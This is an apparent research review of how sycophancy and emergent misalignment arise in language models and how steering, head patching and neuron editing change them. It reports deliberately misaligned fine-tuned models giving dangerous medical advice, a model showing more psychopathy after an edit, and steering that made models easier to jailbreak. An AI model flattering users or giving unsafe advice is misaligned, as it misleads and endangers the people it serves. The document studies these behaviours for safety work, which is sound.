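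These experiments support a modest version of the readout claim, in which the clearest signal of a trait often appears after the computation that produces it, and a vector that detects the trait may have little influence over it. The experiments don't show that the earlier computation that produces the trait is general-purpose, because a dedicated sycophancy circuit in layers 12 to 16 would also leave a readable signal at layer 21.

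### Locating a fact and editing it

Even an experiment that intervenes on the model may fail to show where an engineer should edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact by *causal tracing*. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. After the researchers added random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. They then restored the clean activations at a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer came back:

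tracing effect = P(Seattle, with noise and some clean layers) − P(Seattle, with noise)

A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact. ROME edits one feed-forward block. For GPT-J, its designers chose layer 6 based on causal tracing results averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing also predicted editing success for individual facts.

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing did not predict how well an edit would succeed. Across 652 facts, the correlation at layer 6 between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At every layer they tried except the last, ROME's average score for replacing the old answer was above 96% of the maximum, so it could override a fact that tracing had located elsewhere. They also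 tried several other kinds of edit, including erasing facts. Tracing predicted success somewhat better for one of these, designed to resemble causal tracing, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing to choose the layer.

For traits, this weakens the link between steps 2 and 3 of the argument. Even if no dedicated part of the model produces sycophancy, an engineer might be able to change it precisely by editing somewhere else. Whether the result carries over from single facts to traits is an open question.

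### Repairing a fine-tuned model with 17 attention heads

Fine-tuning allows a more direct test because a researcher can compare the same network before and after it acquires a trait. The researcher who compressed single layers made this comparison using a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that gives dangerous medical advice. It comes from a public collection of models that other researchers deliberately misaligned by training a LoRA on narrow, harmful data. Such training often causes *emergent misalignment*, in which a model also behaves badly on subjects that the fine-tuning data didn't cover.

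The aim was to find the smallest set of parts that would make the bad model safe if they behaved as they do in the clean model. Each of the 784 attention heads counted as one unit. The researcher also cut each layer's feed-forward block into eight slices of 2,368 neurons, which added 224 units and brought the total to 1,008. The search had four steps:

1. Estimate from the LoRA's weights how much it changed each unit, and keep 200 candidates.
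2. Run both models on the same medical questions, paste each candidate's output from the clean model into the bad one, and keep the candidates that shift its answers clearly towards safety.
3. Test the survivors on ARC questions, to catch units that affect the model's answers generally.
4. Combine the best units one at a time, keeping each only if it improves the set and the ARC score stays within a fixed limit.

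The search ended with 17 attention heads, all in layers 12 to 19, and no feed-forward slices. A language model that did not know which condition had produced which answer then graded replies to 36 new medical questions. The researcher compared the 17 heads with several alternatives, including a *crosscoder*, a tool that looks for features that one of two models has and the other lacks:

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
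|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Bad model with 17 heads from the clean model | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Bad model with three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Bad model with one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Bad model with an instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |
| Bad model with an edit to the best crosscoder feature | 1 | 4 | 31 |

Accuracy on the ARC questions stayed at 100% in every condition. The 17 heads yielded four more safe replies out of 36 than the example answers did, which could easily be chance. The difference between one unsafe reply and nine is less likely to be chance.

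The repair also worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with similar bad medical training, but it needed a looser limit on changes to the ARC score. Under the original limit, which the researcher had tuned on Qwen, the search stopped after five units. With the looser limit it found 14. The repaired Llama model then gave 19 safe answers to 30 questions, compared with 3 before the repair and 24 for the clean model. On the same questions, the repaired Qwen model gave 25 safe answers and the clean Qwen model gave 22. That difference is probably noise, since a repaired model is unlikely to be safer than the clean model it borrowed from.

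### Did the bad training build anything new?

The researcher's explanation is that fine-tuning only rearranged mechanisms the model already had. The safe behaviour would then still be present under the LoRA but outweighed by the unsafe one, and a small intervention would restore it. Three observations suggest this. The units that the LoRA changed most were not the ones that mattered most for behaviour (the rank correlation was −0.167). The crosscoder found no feature that belonged only to the bad model. On prompts unrelated to medicine, the two models agreed on the most likely next token 83% of the time. The reverse experiment, adding the bad direction to the clean model, did little to make its advice unsafe, which would also make sense if the direction had no new mechanism behind it.

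This evidence is not conclusive, and the researcher presents it as an interpretation. The experiments used one random seed and two LoRA models. Full fine-tuning changes the original weights, which might make the behaviour much harder to undo.

The position of the 17 heads also doesn't establish that the model gained no new machinery. According to the researcher's description, the LoRA was added to the feed-forward blocks. If so, the heads' own weights never changed, and their outputs differed only because their inputs did. Copying clean outputs into the heads may have blocked a harmful signal from a new source in the feed-forward blocks. The bad advice would then depend on old heads, but its source could still be new.

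The clean model has processed the same prompt, so the copied outputs also carry information about the question. Some of what looks like a restored ability may be the clean model's answer passing through the 17 heads. Copying these heads shifted the medical score by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for a random set. But it also shifted the score on the ARC questions by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random set. The heads evidently carry something that matters for science questions too, as one would expect of shared machinery.

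*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) offers evidence that narrow fine-tuning does add something compact. It covers 33 fine-tuned models, built on base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B from the same collection that were trained on bad medical advice. It subtracts the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of ordinary web text. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the average difference corresponded to words such as "stocks" and "investing", although the web text was unrelated to finance. Adding more of this difference to the model's activations made it produce text like its fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the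 models.

Narrow fine-tuning can leave a shift in the activations that is the same on nearly every prompt. Removing the shift made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data. The shift is a sort of addition that an engineer can find and remove, but it doesn't have to be a new mechanism, since it could work by making existing behaviour more likely. It mostly disappeared when the training data included unrelated text, so models with broader training, such as ordinary chat models, may not have one.

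### Fine-tuning as a thin layer

Controlled experiments support the idea that fine-tuning leaves a model's underlying abilities in place. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) trained models on artificial tasks whose rules they knew exactly, so they could check which abilities a model still had after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning rarely altered the abilities themselves. Typically the model learned what they call a wrapper, a minimal transformation on top of its old abilities that made them look changed. When further training made a hidden ability useful again, the model resumed using it after only a few steps.

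Fine-tuned misbehaviour also seems to depend on what the model was like beforehand. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, which found that models learn to be generally misaligned more easily than they learn to misbehave in only one area. The general solution was also more efficient and more stable. This makes sense if a model already represents something like a bad character, because adopting the whole character may take a smaller change than learning to give bad financial advice while staying honest about everything else.

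Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrower solution by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No run learned the advice equally well while staying meaningfully better behaved elsewhere. Such a solution may still exist, since they varied little besides the schedule. They also used the original model's activations on test questions to predict how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers would be. These predictions explained 20–50% of the variation between questions. The existing model therefore influenced where the misbehaviour appeared, but the fine-tuning data mattered too.

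Other recent work questions how solid emergent misalignment is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery, and the researchers found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the cause of the broad generalisation is still contested, and cites evidence that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability. A model may give worse advice because it has become less competent, which would be little evidence of a bad character.

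### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, proposes a broader account of where a chat model's character comes from. In *pre-training*, the first and longest phase of training, a model learns to predict text from books, websites and other sources. To predict what a character in a novel will say next, it helps to represent the character's beliefs, aims and temperament. According to the paper, the model therefore learns to write in the voices of many *personas*, and *post-training*, the later phase that turns it into a chat assistant, selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it.

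On this account, sycophancy in a chatbot uses the same representations that the model needs to write a flatterer's dialogue. Marks and colleagues cite several findings in support:

- Tools that break a model's activations down into separate features usually still work after post-training, even if researchers built them on the model as it was before.
- Features for sycophancy and sarcasm, which are active on texts in which people show those traits, produce the same behaviour in the Assistant when researchers add them to its activations.
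- An axis in activation space that distinguishes the Assistant from other personas already exists before post-training, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters.
- In misaligned versions of GPT-4o, a feature that strongly controls the misbehaviour is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

The account also explains why models trained on insecure code can start to express hostility to humans, but don't if the prompts in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is the same in both cases, but it suggests a malicious or careless writer only when nobody asked for it to be insecure. When the prompt does ask, the code just suggests someone following instructions.

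Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Some representations in chat models do not come from pre-training, and those that do may be easier to interpret with current tools, so researchers may overestimate how much is reused. The evidence also concerns representations more than mechanisms. A model could represent flattery the same way in a novel and in a conversation, but still have acquired during post-training a separate circuit that controls when it flatters the user.

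### Why a thin layer cuts both ways

Suppose that fine-tuning does mostly add a thin layer to existing machinery. This supports step 1 of the argument, but it doesn't settle whether removing a trait must do harm. The cartoon version of sycophancy from earlier shows why:

pull towards agreeing = a · (user's belief) + b · (politeness) − c · (truth)

Suppose the three quantities in brackets all equal 1 on some prompt, and the model starts with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 3. The pull is −1, so the model disagrees with the user. Fine-tuning then lowers c to 1, which raises the pull to +1. The model now agrees, although it computes nothing new. Setting c back to 3 removes the sycophancy without harming anything else. If an engineer can't find c and instead deletes the model's representation of the user's belief, the pull falls to 0. The model is then less sycophantic, but it can no longer explain to users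 where their reasoning went wrong.

With a LoRA, the thin layer is separate, because the model runs on the original weights W plus a learned update BA, and an engineer can drop BA. Dropping it also discards whatever else the fine-tuning taught, which is why the researcher who repaired the medical models wanted to restore only a few heads. In an ordinary chat model, post-training has usually changed the main weights. The changes that encourage flattery are in the same matrices as those that teach the model to follow instructions, so there may be nothing separate to remove.

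The 17-head repair also needed a second model with the same internal coordinates but without the unwanted behaviour. Engineers normally have no such model for sycophancy in a released chat model. The closest candidate is the chat model before post-training, but using its outputs would also bring back the behaviour of a model that hasn't been trained as an assistant. Engineers therefore have to find the parts involved in sycophancy by damaging or steering the chat model itself.

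Abilities suppressed by a wrapper return quickly, so Jain and colleagues warn that developers can accidentally remove safety training when they fine-tune a model for an unrelated purpose. Similarly, an edit that suppresses sycophancy but leaves the machinery behind it intact would spare the model's other abilities, but the sycophancy might return.

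## How can a trait edit be told apart from general damage?

Almost any damage to a language model can lower its sycophancy score. Suppose a model gives the sycophantic answer on 97% of two-choice items, and a clumsy edit leaves it guessing at random on 30% of them. The new score is

0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 50% = 82.9%

The edit did nothing specific to sycophancy, although the 14-point fall could be mistaken for modest progress. The same problem arises when a judge scores free text, because gibberish from a damaged model contains no flattery. Researchers therefore compare the edit with controls to see how much of the change general damage alone would have caused.

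### An unrelated task in the same format

The easiest control is to test the edited model on questions unrelated to the trait. If the model above answers 98% of two-choice science questions correctly, guessing on 30% of them lowers its score to 83.6%. This drop is about as large as the drop in the trait score, so general damage accounts for the whole change in the trait.

This only works if the control resembles the trait test. If the control had four options per question, guessing would succeed only 25% of the time, so the control would lose 22 points and sycophancy would look unusually resistant. If it had two options but started at 70%, it would lose 6 points, and the same clumsy edit would seem to target sycophancy. An experiment that compressed single layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct therefore used science questions padded to match the sycophancy prompts.

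Even with a well-matched task, if the model gives the sycophantic answer only slightly more probability than the alternative but gives the correct science answer much more, any disturbance would flip the sycophantic answers first. To rule this out, a researcher has to disturb the model in other ways and test it on the same trait items.

### A random direction of equal size

For steering, the obvious comparison is a random vector of the same length. It is nearly perpendicular to the trait direction, so it disturbs the model without carrying information about the trait.

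Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, ran this control and two harder ones on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, and computed the steering vectors as differences of means. Raj fixed 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength before the final test, then compared each steering vector with 20 directions of each control type. The score was the probability the model gave to the answer matching the behaviour.

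| Direction added | Mean shift in the intended direction | Settings in which the learned direction beat the 97.5th percentile of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 12.4 points | |
| Random, equal length | 0.1 points | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.1 points | 72% |
| Random, equal disturbance of unrelated outputs | 0.3 points | 84% |

The first control, a random vector of the same length, rules out the possibility that adding any vector of that length would have had the same effect. But a random vector is also chosen without regard to the axes along which the model's activations normally vary. A learned direction might have a stronger effect than a random one just because it lies along axes that later layers respond to, regardless of how the training pairs were labelled.

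### Shuffled labels

To test that, a researcher keeps the same pairs of examples and the same averaging, but tosses a coin for each pair to decide which side counts as sycophantic. If d_i is the difference between the two sides of pair i, the control direction is

v = (1/N) Σ s_i d_i

where each s_i is +1 or −1 at random. The shuffling is meant to cancel whatever the pairs have in common.

A control direction made by shuffling the labels within pairs can still contain part of the trait direction. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector d, the shuffled average would be a multiple of d, usually a small one. Rescaling it to the standard length would give exactly d or −d, so the control would be the trait direction itself or its opposite. Real pairs also differ in unrelated ways, which weakens the effect, but adding more pairs doesn't remove it, because the shared and unrelated parts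 of the average shrink at the same rate.

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured this on Qwen3-14B with 128 pairs designed to reduce sycophancy. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. The standard deviation of the cosine was 0.58, compared with 0.014 for random directions. This probably explains the odd pattern in Raj's table. The effects of shuffled directions close to the learned one and of those close to its opposite cancel in the mean, but the first group still fills the top of the range, which makes it hard for the learned direction to score higher. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines, which can be computed with one line of linear algebra, along with the result.

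Another control is a vector built the same way for a competing target. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) uses the vector for a competing ethical framework as the control and, according to its title, finds the two interchangeable. A vector that only made the model talk about morality could easily outperform random directions but do no better than this control. For sycophancy, a suitable control might be a politeness vector.

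### Equal disturbance of unrelated outputs

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. A fairer control matches the disturbance itself, usually measured by the *KL divergence* between the original next-token probabilities p and the edited ones q:

KL = Σ p · log(p/q)

It is zero if the edit changes nothing. If the original model gives two tokens 50% each and the edited model gives them 71% and 29%, it is about 0.1. For small edits,

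KL ≈ ½ c² · vᵀFv

where c is the steering strength, v is a direction of length 1, and F is a matrix that records how sensitive the output is to shifts in each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for the trait direction as for a random one, the random vector needs twice the length to disturb the model equally. At equal length it would be too weak a dose to serve as a control.

Luo and colleagues scaled every direction to give a divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts, without looking at the sycophancy scores. The learned direction then shifted Qwen3-14B's preference away from sycophantic answers by an average of 4.23 logits. None of 320 random directions shifted it as much, but their average shift was 1.12 logits, 26% of the learned direction's. Disturbing this model in almost any way seems to have made it somewhat less sycophantic.

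Raj found almost no such effect, perhaps partly because the 109 settings included steering both towards and away from each behaviour. A general drift in one direction counts as a gain in half of these cases and a loss in the other half, so it tends to cancel out in the average.

The learned direction did not pass every test that Luo and colleagues had registered in advance. Four of the 320 shuffled directions had a larger effect than the learned direction, but the threshold allowed at most two. All four had cosine similarities above 0.8 with the learned direction. Steering also moved the model the wrong way by 1.5 logits or more on at least seven of the 128 test items, which can't be seen from the average.

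A vector can also beat the random controls without being the model's only sycophancy direction. In this experiment, directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the learned one produced 73% of its effect. If that holds beyond the single model and layer tested, engineers could search many directions for one that does less harm.

### Behaviour close to the trait

Tests of unrelated abilities can miss damage to closely related ones. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models with up to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests. The models kept their general abilities and still refused harmful requests asked plainly, but they became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Goyal and Daumé also reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight tested general abilities, two tested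 related behaviour at least partly, and none tested whether that behaviour held up under attack.

For sycophancy, the closest related behaviour is agreeing with users who are right. An edit that made the model contradict everyone would score very well on a test in which every user is wrong. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote two prompts for each of 64 science facts, one from a user who has the fact wrong and one from a user who has it right. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored each model by its preference between complete answers and, separately, by its preference between continuations.

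Steering improved the score in all four combinations when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered the score by more than the allowed margin when the user was right, which looks more like a habit of opposing the user than better judgement. Only Qwen3-14B, scored on complete answers, passed both tests.

Another useful check is to reverse the vector. General damage should worsen a score in either direction, whereas a specific effect should change sign. In the experiment on Qwen3-14B, the original vector shifted the preference by +4.23 logits and the reversed vector shifted it by −3.90, a nearly equal shift in the opposite direction.

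### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

The researcher who repaired bad medical models with 17 attention heads also ran the experiment in reverse, to test whether a single direction was enough to cause bad advice. The researcher ran the clean and bad versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same medical prompts, took the average difference between their activations, and added it to the clean model at layer 15. The researcher scaled it to half the typical size of the activations there, the setting at which it beat a random direction by the most on the multiple-choice score (the logit of the safe answer minus the logit of the unsafe one). A language model then graded written replies to 15 questions without being told the condition.

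| Condition | Multiple-choice margin | Safe replies | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | +25.1 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad-advice direction added | −0.2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Random direction of equal size added | +19.9 | 12 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the written advice stayed safe after the injection, even though the injection looks completely successful on the multiple-choice score and the random control seems to confirm that it is specific. The model gave five fewer safe replies with the injection than without it, and two fewer with a random direction. The difference of three replies out of 15 could easily be chance.

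On a single question, a margin of −0.2 would mean a 45% chance of choosing the safe label, which is too close to even to count as a preference for bad advice. The test also covers only one token, while a written reply consists of hundreds. A reply that starts out sensibly is likely to continue that way, which may be why the injection affected the label much more than the advice.

Multiple-choice scores can also understate how safely a model behaves. The 17-head repair brought the bad model's margin to only +14.2, compared with the clean model's +25.6 on that set of questions, but the repaired model gave nearly as many safe replies as the clean model did. An instruction to be safe scored slightly higher than three safe example answers (+12.7 versus +11.7), but the examples produced more than twice as many safe replies.

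The two kinds of test agree more for some behaviours than for others. Raj had a blinded language model grade free text on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering away from sycophancy lowered the average grade from 2.29 to 1.35, and steering towards it raised the grade to 2.77. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the grade from 1.86 to about 2.08, as one would expect from general damage.

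Written answers need a reliable judge, however. Luo and colleagues had three people grade replies to the mirrored science prompts, and their automatic judge agreed with them too poorly to meet the standard set in advance. The earlier results for two models were also reversed under human grading. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which had failed on the preference scores, stated the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often after steering, without getting worse for users who were right. Qwen3-14B, which had passed on complete answers, improved by less than 2 points.

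### Setting the capability check for each model

Many searches for an edit limit how much a control score may change. A limit that is too loose lets through edits that damage the model, while one that is too tight rules out nearly every edit, and the result looks like evidence that the trait can't be edited.

A second problem arose when the same researcher tried to repair Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The limit depended on the model's margin on science questions, which was smaller for Llama than for Qwen. Suppose the rule allows a 10% change, and the margin is 20 logits in one model and 5 in the other. The science score can then shift by 2 logits in the first model but only 0.5 in the second. A head that shifts it by 1 logit passes in the first and fails in the second, even if the shift causes no wrong answers in either.

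With the limit tuned on Qwen, the search stopped early and Llama barely improved. The researcher then tried 13 settings on Llama. A looser limit led to the successful repair, with ARC accuracy unchanged at 94%, and removing the limit gave the same score. The apparent null result had come from the check, which stopped the search too early. One of 13 settings may look good by luck, so it matters that the researcher judged the final repair on questions held back from the search.

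The choice of benchmark needs the same care. In Raj's experiments, MMLU was often the benchmark closest to breaking the limit for Llama 3.1, while HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, was often the closest for the other three models. A check that used only one of them would have been strict for some models and lenient for others. Even an edit that passes all the chosen benchmarks can harm abilities that none of them covers.

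*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has the widest set of checks so far. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, compares 23 methods for making a model bring up one of 500 concepts, using Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. An overall damage score averages 11 measures, including fluency, MMLU, mathematics, social bias and wrongful refusals. The suite tests most methods at many strengths, so a method can't look good because of one lucky setting.

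Methods that expressed the concept more strongly generally did more damage. One of the strongest, A-PSR, raised concept expression in the larger model by 1.30 on a two-point scale but worsened the 11 measures by an average of 12% of their ranges. Every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also did more damage. This held under nearly all of a million random weightings of the measures, although less reliably when a few measures dominated. The ranking may not apply to removing sycophancy, which is a different task from adding a concept.

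The measures often ranked the methods differently. Wrongful refusals in particular were only weakly related to most of the other measures, so a good MMLU score is little help in predicting them. Results also varied with the language of the test. Yang and colleagues found that, on the smaller model, 11 of 13 methods made answers stray further from the instruction in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish than in English.

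### How many questions a capability check needs

A *capability budget* is the largest loss of capability that an edit may cause. Raj allowed a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. An edit passed only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in score, not just the measured change, stayed within the budget. This makes a harmful edit less likely to pass by chance, but a harmless edit can fail.

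Take a benchmark with 1,500 questions, the number that Raj used for MMLU. Suppose an edit changes whether the model is right on 4% of them, with as many answers going from wrong to right as from right to wrong. True accuracy stays the same. Each question contributes a change of −1, 0 or +1, with a variance of 0.04, so the 95% margin on the average change is

1.96 × √(0.04 / 1,500) ≈ 0.0101, or 1.01 percentage points

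To pass a 1-point budget, the edited model would have to score at least slightly better than the original in the sample, which happens only about half the time when the edit is harmless. A harmless edit would pass on all three of three independent benchmarks of this kind about one time in eight. With a 3-point budget, it would almost always pass.

Raj's results are consistent with this calculation. Only 9 of the 24 edits selected under the 1-point budget passed the capability check on new questions, and Raj notes that sampling error may account for some of the failures. A single benchmark would need about 5,200 questions for a harmless edit that changes 4% of answers to pass a 1-point budget 95% of the time.

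These figures assume that both models answer the same questions. If they answered different sets of 1,500, and each got about 60% right, the margin would be 3.5 points. Small tests are weak evidence that an edit is harmless. With 150 questions and 4% of answers changing, the margin is 3.2 points, so a 3-point fall in the control score could be real damage or chance.

### What a sound claim must report

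- The change in the trait score next to the change on an unrelated task with the same format, a similar starting score and prompts of similar length.
- The effect of many random edits that disturb unrelated outputs equally, and, if there are shuffled-label controls, their cosines with the tested direction.
- The effect on closely related behaviour, such as agreement with users who are right.
- Written answers from a blinded comparison, including the number of very bad ones and how well the judge agrees with people. Benchmarks can miss a loss of coherence that is plain in the text.
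- The capability budget, and how the researcher set it for that particular model.
- The capability change on each benchmark, with its confidence interval, the number of questions and the share of answers that changed.
- Results on questions that played no part in choosing the edit.

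## Do traits and general tasks use the same parts of the model?

One way to test whether a trait and a general task use the same parts of a model is to change the parts that seem to produce the trait and then give the model a mathematics test. If the score falls, the edit may have changed parts the model also uses for mathematics. If the score holds, the parts may be specific to the trait, or the test may have missed the damage. Researchers who ran such experiments have reached opposite conclusions, sometimes about the same model.

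### Personality edits that damage arithmetic

*Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced NPTI, which compares how often each neuron is active when a model plays a character high in a personality trait and when it plays one low in that trait. It then changes the activations of the neurons that differ while the model runs. In that paper, most general capability scores declined only slightly.

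Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DPN-LE*, measured much larger losses. They used NPTI to raise and lower each of the Big Five traits in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, changing about 20,000 neurons per trait, or just under 5% of the total. Before any edit, the model scored 75.4% on GSM8K. The table shows how many percentage points it gained or lost with NPTI and with DPN-LE, the more selective method they propose.

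| Trait | NPTI, trait raised | NPTI, trait lowered | DPN-LE, trait raised | DPN-LE, trait lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −17.6 | −66.0 | −15.6 | −5.0 |
| Conscientiousness | −5.2 | −29.3 | −5.4 | −1.7 |
| Extraversion | −14.6 | −60.3 | −6.0 | −13.2 |
| Agreeableness | −15.1 | −33.2 | −5.8 | +1.1 |
| Neuroticism | −27.6 | −15.1 | −18.8 | −7.0 |
| Average | −16.0 | −40.8 | −10.3 | −5.1 |

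After NPTI lowered openness, the model solved only 9% of the problems. Lowering a trait with NPTI did more harm than raising it, except for neuroticism. Zheng and colleagues suggest that lowering a trait is harder because it requires suppressing patterns the model normally expresses. But their own method did more harm on average when it raised traits, so the difference probably comes more from NPTI than from personality.

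The damage also varied between tests. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, NPTI lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 5 to 6 points on average, from 66.4%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, the share changed by less than 2 points on average, but it started at only 13% and had little room to fall.

### Selecting fewer neurons

Zheng and colleagues suspected that many of the neurons NPTI changes have little to do with personality. DPN-LE therefore starts with 1,000 questions for each trait and presents each of them with a description of a character high in the trait and with a description of one low in it. It keeps a neuron only if the neuron passes two rules:

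|high average − low average| / σ > 0.8

|high average − low average| is among the largest 0.5%

The averages are the neuron's mean activations under the two kinds of description, and σ is the typical spread within each kind. Suppose a neuron averages 1.2 for the high descriptions and 0.2 for the low ones, with a spread of 0.5. The difference is 1.0, which is twice the spread, so the neuron passes the first rule. It probably passes the second too if few other neurons differ by as much. A neuron that averages 0.05 and 0.01 with a spread of 0.02 also has a ratio of 2, but its difference of 0.04 is too small for the second rule.

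DPN-LE adds a multiple of the difference to each selected neuron's activation to raise the trait, and subtracts that multiple to lower it. It changes about 1,400 neurons, or 0.5% of those in layers 12 to 31.

In layer 12, the share of neurons that pass the first rule on its own ranges from 21% for agreeableness to 41% for openness. Information about a trait is therefore spread over a large part of the layer, as one would expect if traits use general-purpose parts of the model. Nearly all the narrowing comes from the second rule. Even for the noisiest traits, the first rule removed only 1–4% of the neurons that had passed the second.

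Neither rule tests whether a neuron also contributes to arithmetic. The selected neurons distinguish high from low expressions of a trait, but they could also be active during a word problem. The remaining losses, which average 10.3 points when DPN-LE raises a trait and 5.1 when it lowers one, suggest that some of them are. Zheng and colleagues attribute the largest losses to overlap between personality neurons and reasoning neurons, and propose excluding neurons whose activity correlates with reasoning tasks.

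DPN-LE's advantage over NPTI is also less clear than it looks in the table. Zheng and colleagues measured DPN-LE's effect on capability at an edit strength that gave an average trait score of 8.0 out of 10. NPTI scored 9.4, and DPN-LE reached its best score of 9.1 only when the strength was chosen separately for each trait. DPN-LE's smaller loss in arithmetic may therefore come partly from a weaker edit. On TriviaQA, DPN-LE did slightly more damage than NPTI, with average losses of 6 to 8 points.

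The best evidence that many of the extra neurons are unnecessary comes from varying their number at a fixed strength. Selecting 3% of the neurons instead of 0.5% raised the average trait score only from 8.59 to 8.68, while fluency fell from 9.33 to 7.78 out of 10.

### Switching off twelve units

The researcher who compressed single layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also looked for the parts responsible for the model's sycophancy. The method was similar to the one that found 17 heads in the medical model, but the researcher switched units off instead of copying them from a second model. The search found 12 units: nine attention heads in layers 10 to 16 and three slices of feed-forward blocks.

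With these units off, the model preferred the sycophantic answer on 78% of two-choice items, down from 97%. The science control fell from 98% to 95%. Risk-seeking went from 43% to 42%, and agreeableness changed by 3 points at most.

General damage can't explain most of this. If the edit made the model guess on some fraction of all items, the fall in the control implies a fraction of

(98 − 95) / (98 − 50) ≈ 6%

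Guessing on 6% of the sycophancy items would lower that score by about 3 points, so about 16 of the 19 points are an effect specific to sycophancy. An engineer can therefore switch off at least some of the parts behind the trait with little harm to performance on science questions. But the model still gave the sycophantic answer on nearly four items out of five, and the researcher thinks the remaining sycophancy comes from many parts that each contribute a little. Those parts may be harder to separate from the ones used for other tasks.

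The search's three highest-scoring candidates were heads in layer 0, the first layer. Each passed the check on science questions, but switching them off one at a time lowered agreeableness from 99% to 51%, 57% and 82%. Two of these scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model may have become unable to compare the options on those items. The researcher was tracking agreeableness as well as capability, so rejected all three. Every later layer can use what layer 0 adds to the residual stream, so it isn't surprising that a head there affects several behaviours.

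### Removing three traits together

Sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness each had a mostly separate set of units in this model. The sets shared at most 8% of their combined units, and removing one trait left the other two nearly unchanged. The researcher then switched off 17 units to reduce all three traits at once, and scores rose for three traits that the model had rarely shown: psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism.

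Some or all of this could be general damage. If the science control started at 98% again, it lost 7 points, which would mean the model guessed on about 15% of items. The last column gives the score each trait would have had if this guessing were the only effect.

| Trait | Before | After | Expected from guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97% | 75% | 90% |
| Agreeableness | 99% | 87% | 92% |
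| Conscientiousness | 95% | 74% | 88% |
| Psychopathy | 9% | 35% | 15% |
| Narcissism | 20% | 36% | 24% |
| Machiavellianism | 14% | 26% | 19% |

Guessing explains some of the increase in every dark trait, but only about 6 of the 26 points for psychopathy. The researcher interprets this to mean that the assistant's polite, deferential character helps to keep these traits down. Alternatively, the model may have rejected the psychopathic answers by smaller margins than the wrong science answers, so the same disturbance flipped more of them. The experiment used one model, one random seed and about 150 two-choice items per trait, so it doesn't show that the model would write more callously.

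### Three heads that control style

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found a much more compact mechanism in the same Qwen model and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and helpless. For each persona, they averaged the difference in activations between responses generated under a system prompt that asked for the persona and responses generated under a neutral one. The direction of this difference in the residual stream changed sharply after one attention block, in layer 20 of Qwen and layer 14 of Llama, and then stayed almost constant.

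They scored each head in that block by how much it contributed to the change:

score of head i = (difference in head i's output) · (difference in the whole block's output)

Three heads in each model, which Izawa and colleagues call *Style Modulation Heads*, scored highly for all six personas. To test these heads, the researchers asked Qwen to adopt a persona and switched off the high-scoring heads in layer 20, then those in layers 15 and 19. Trait scores fell sharply, but not when random heads were switched off instead. MMLU accuracy and text coherence held steady. So did the model's ability to follow instructions about format and content, at least when only the layer 20 heads were off.

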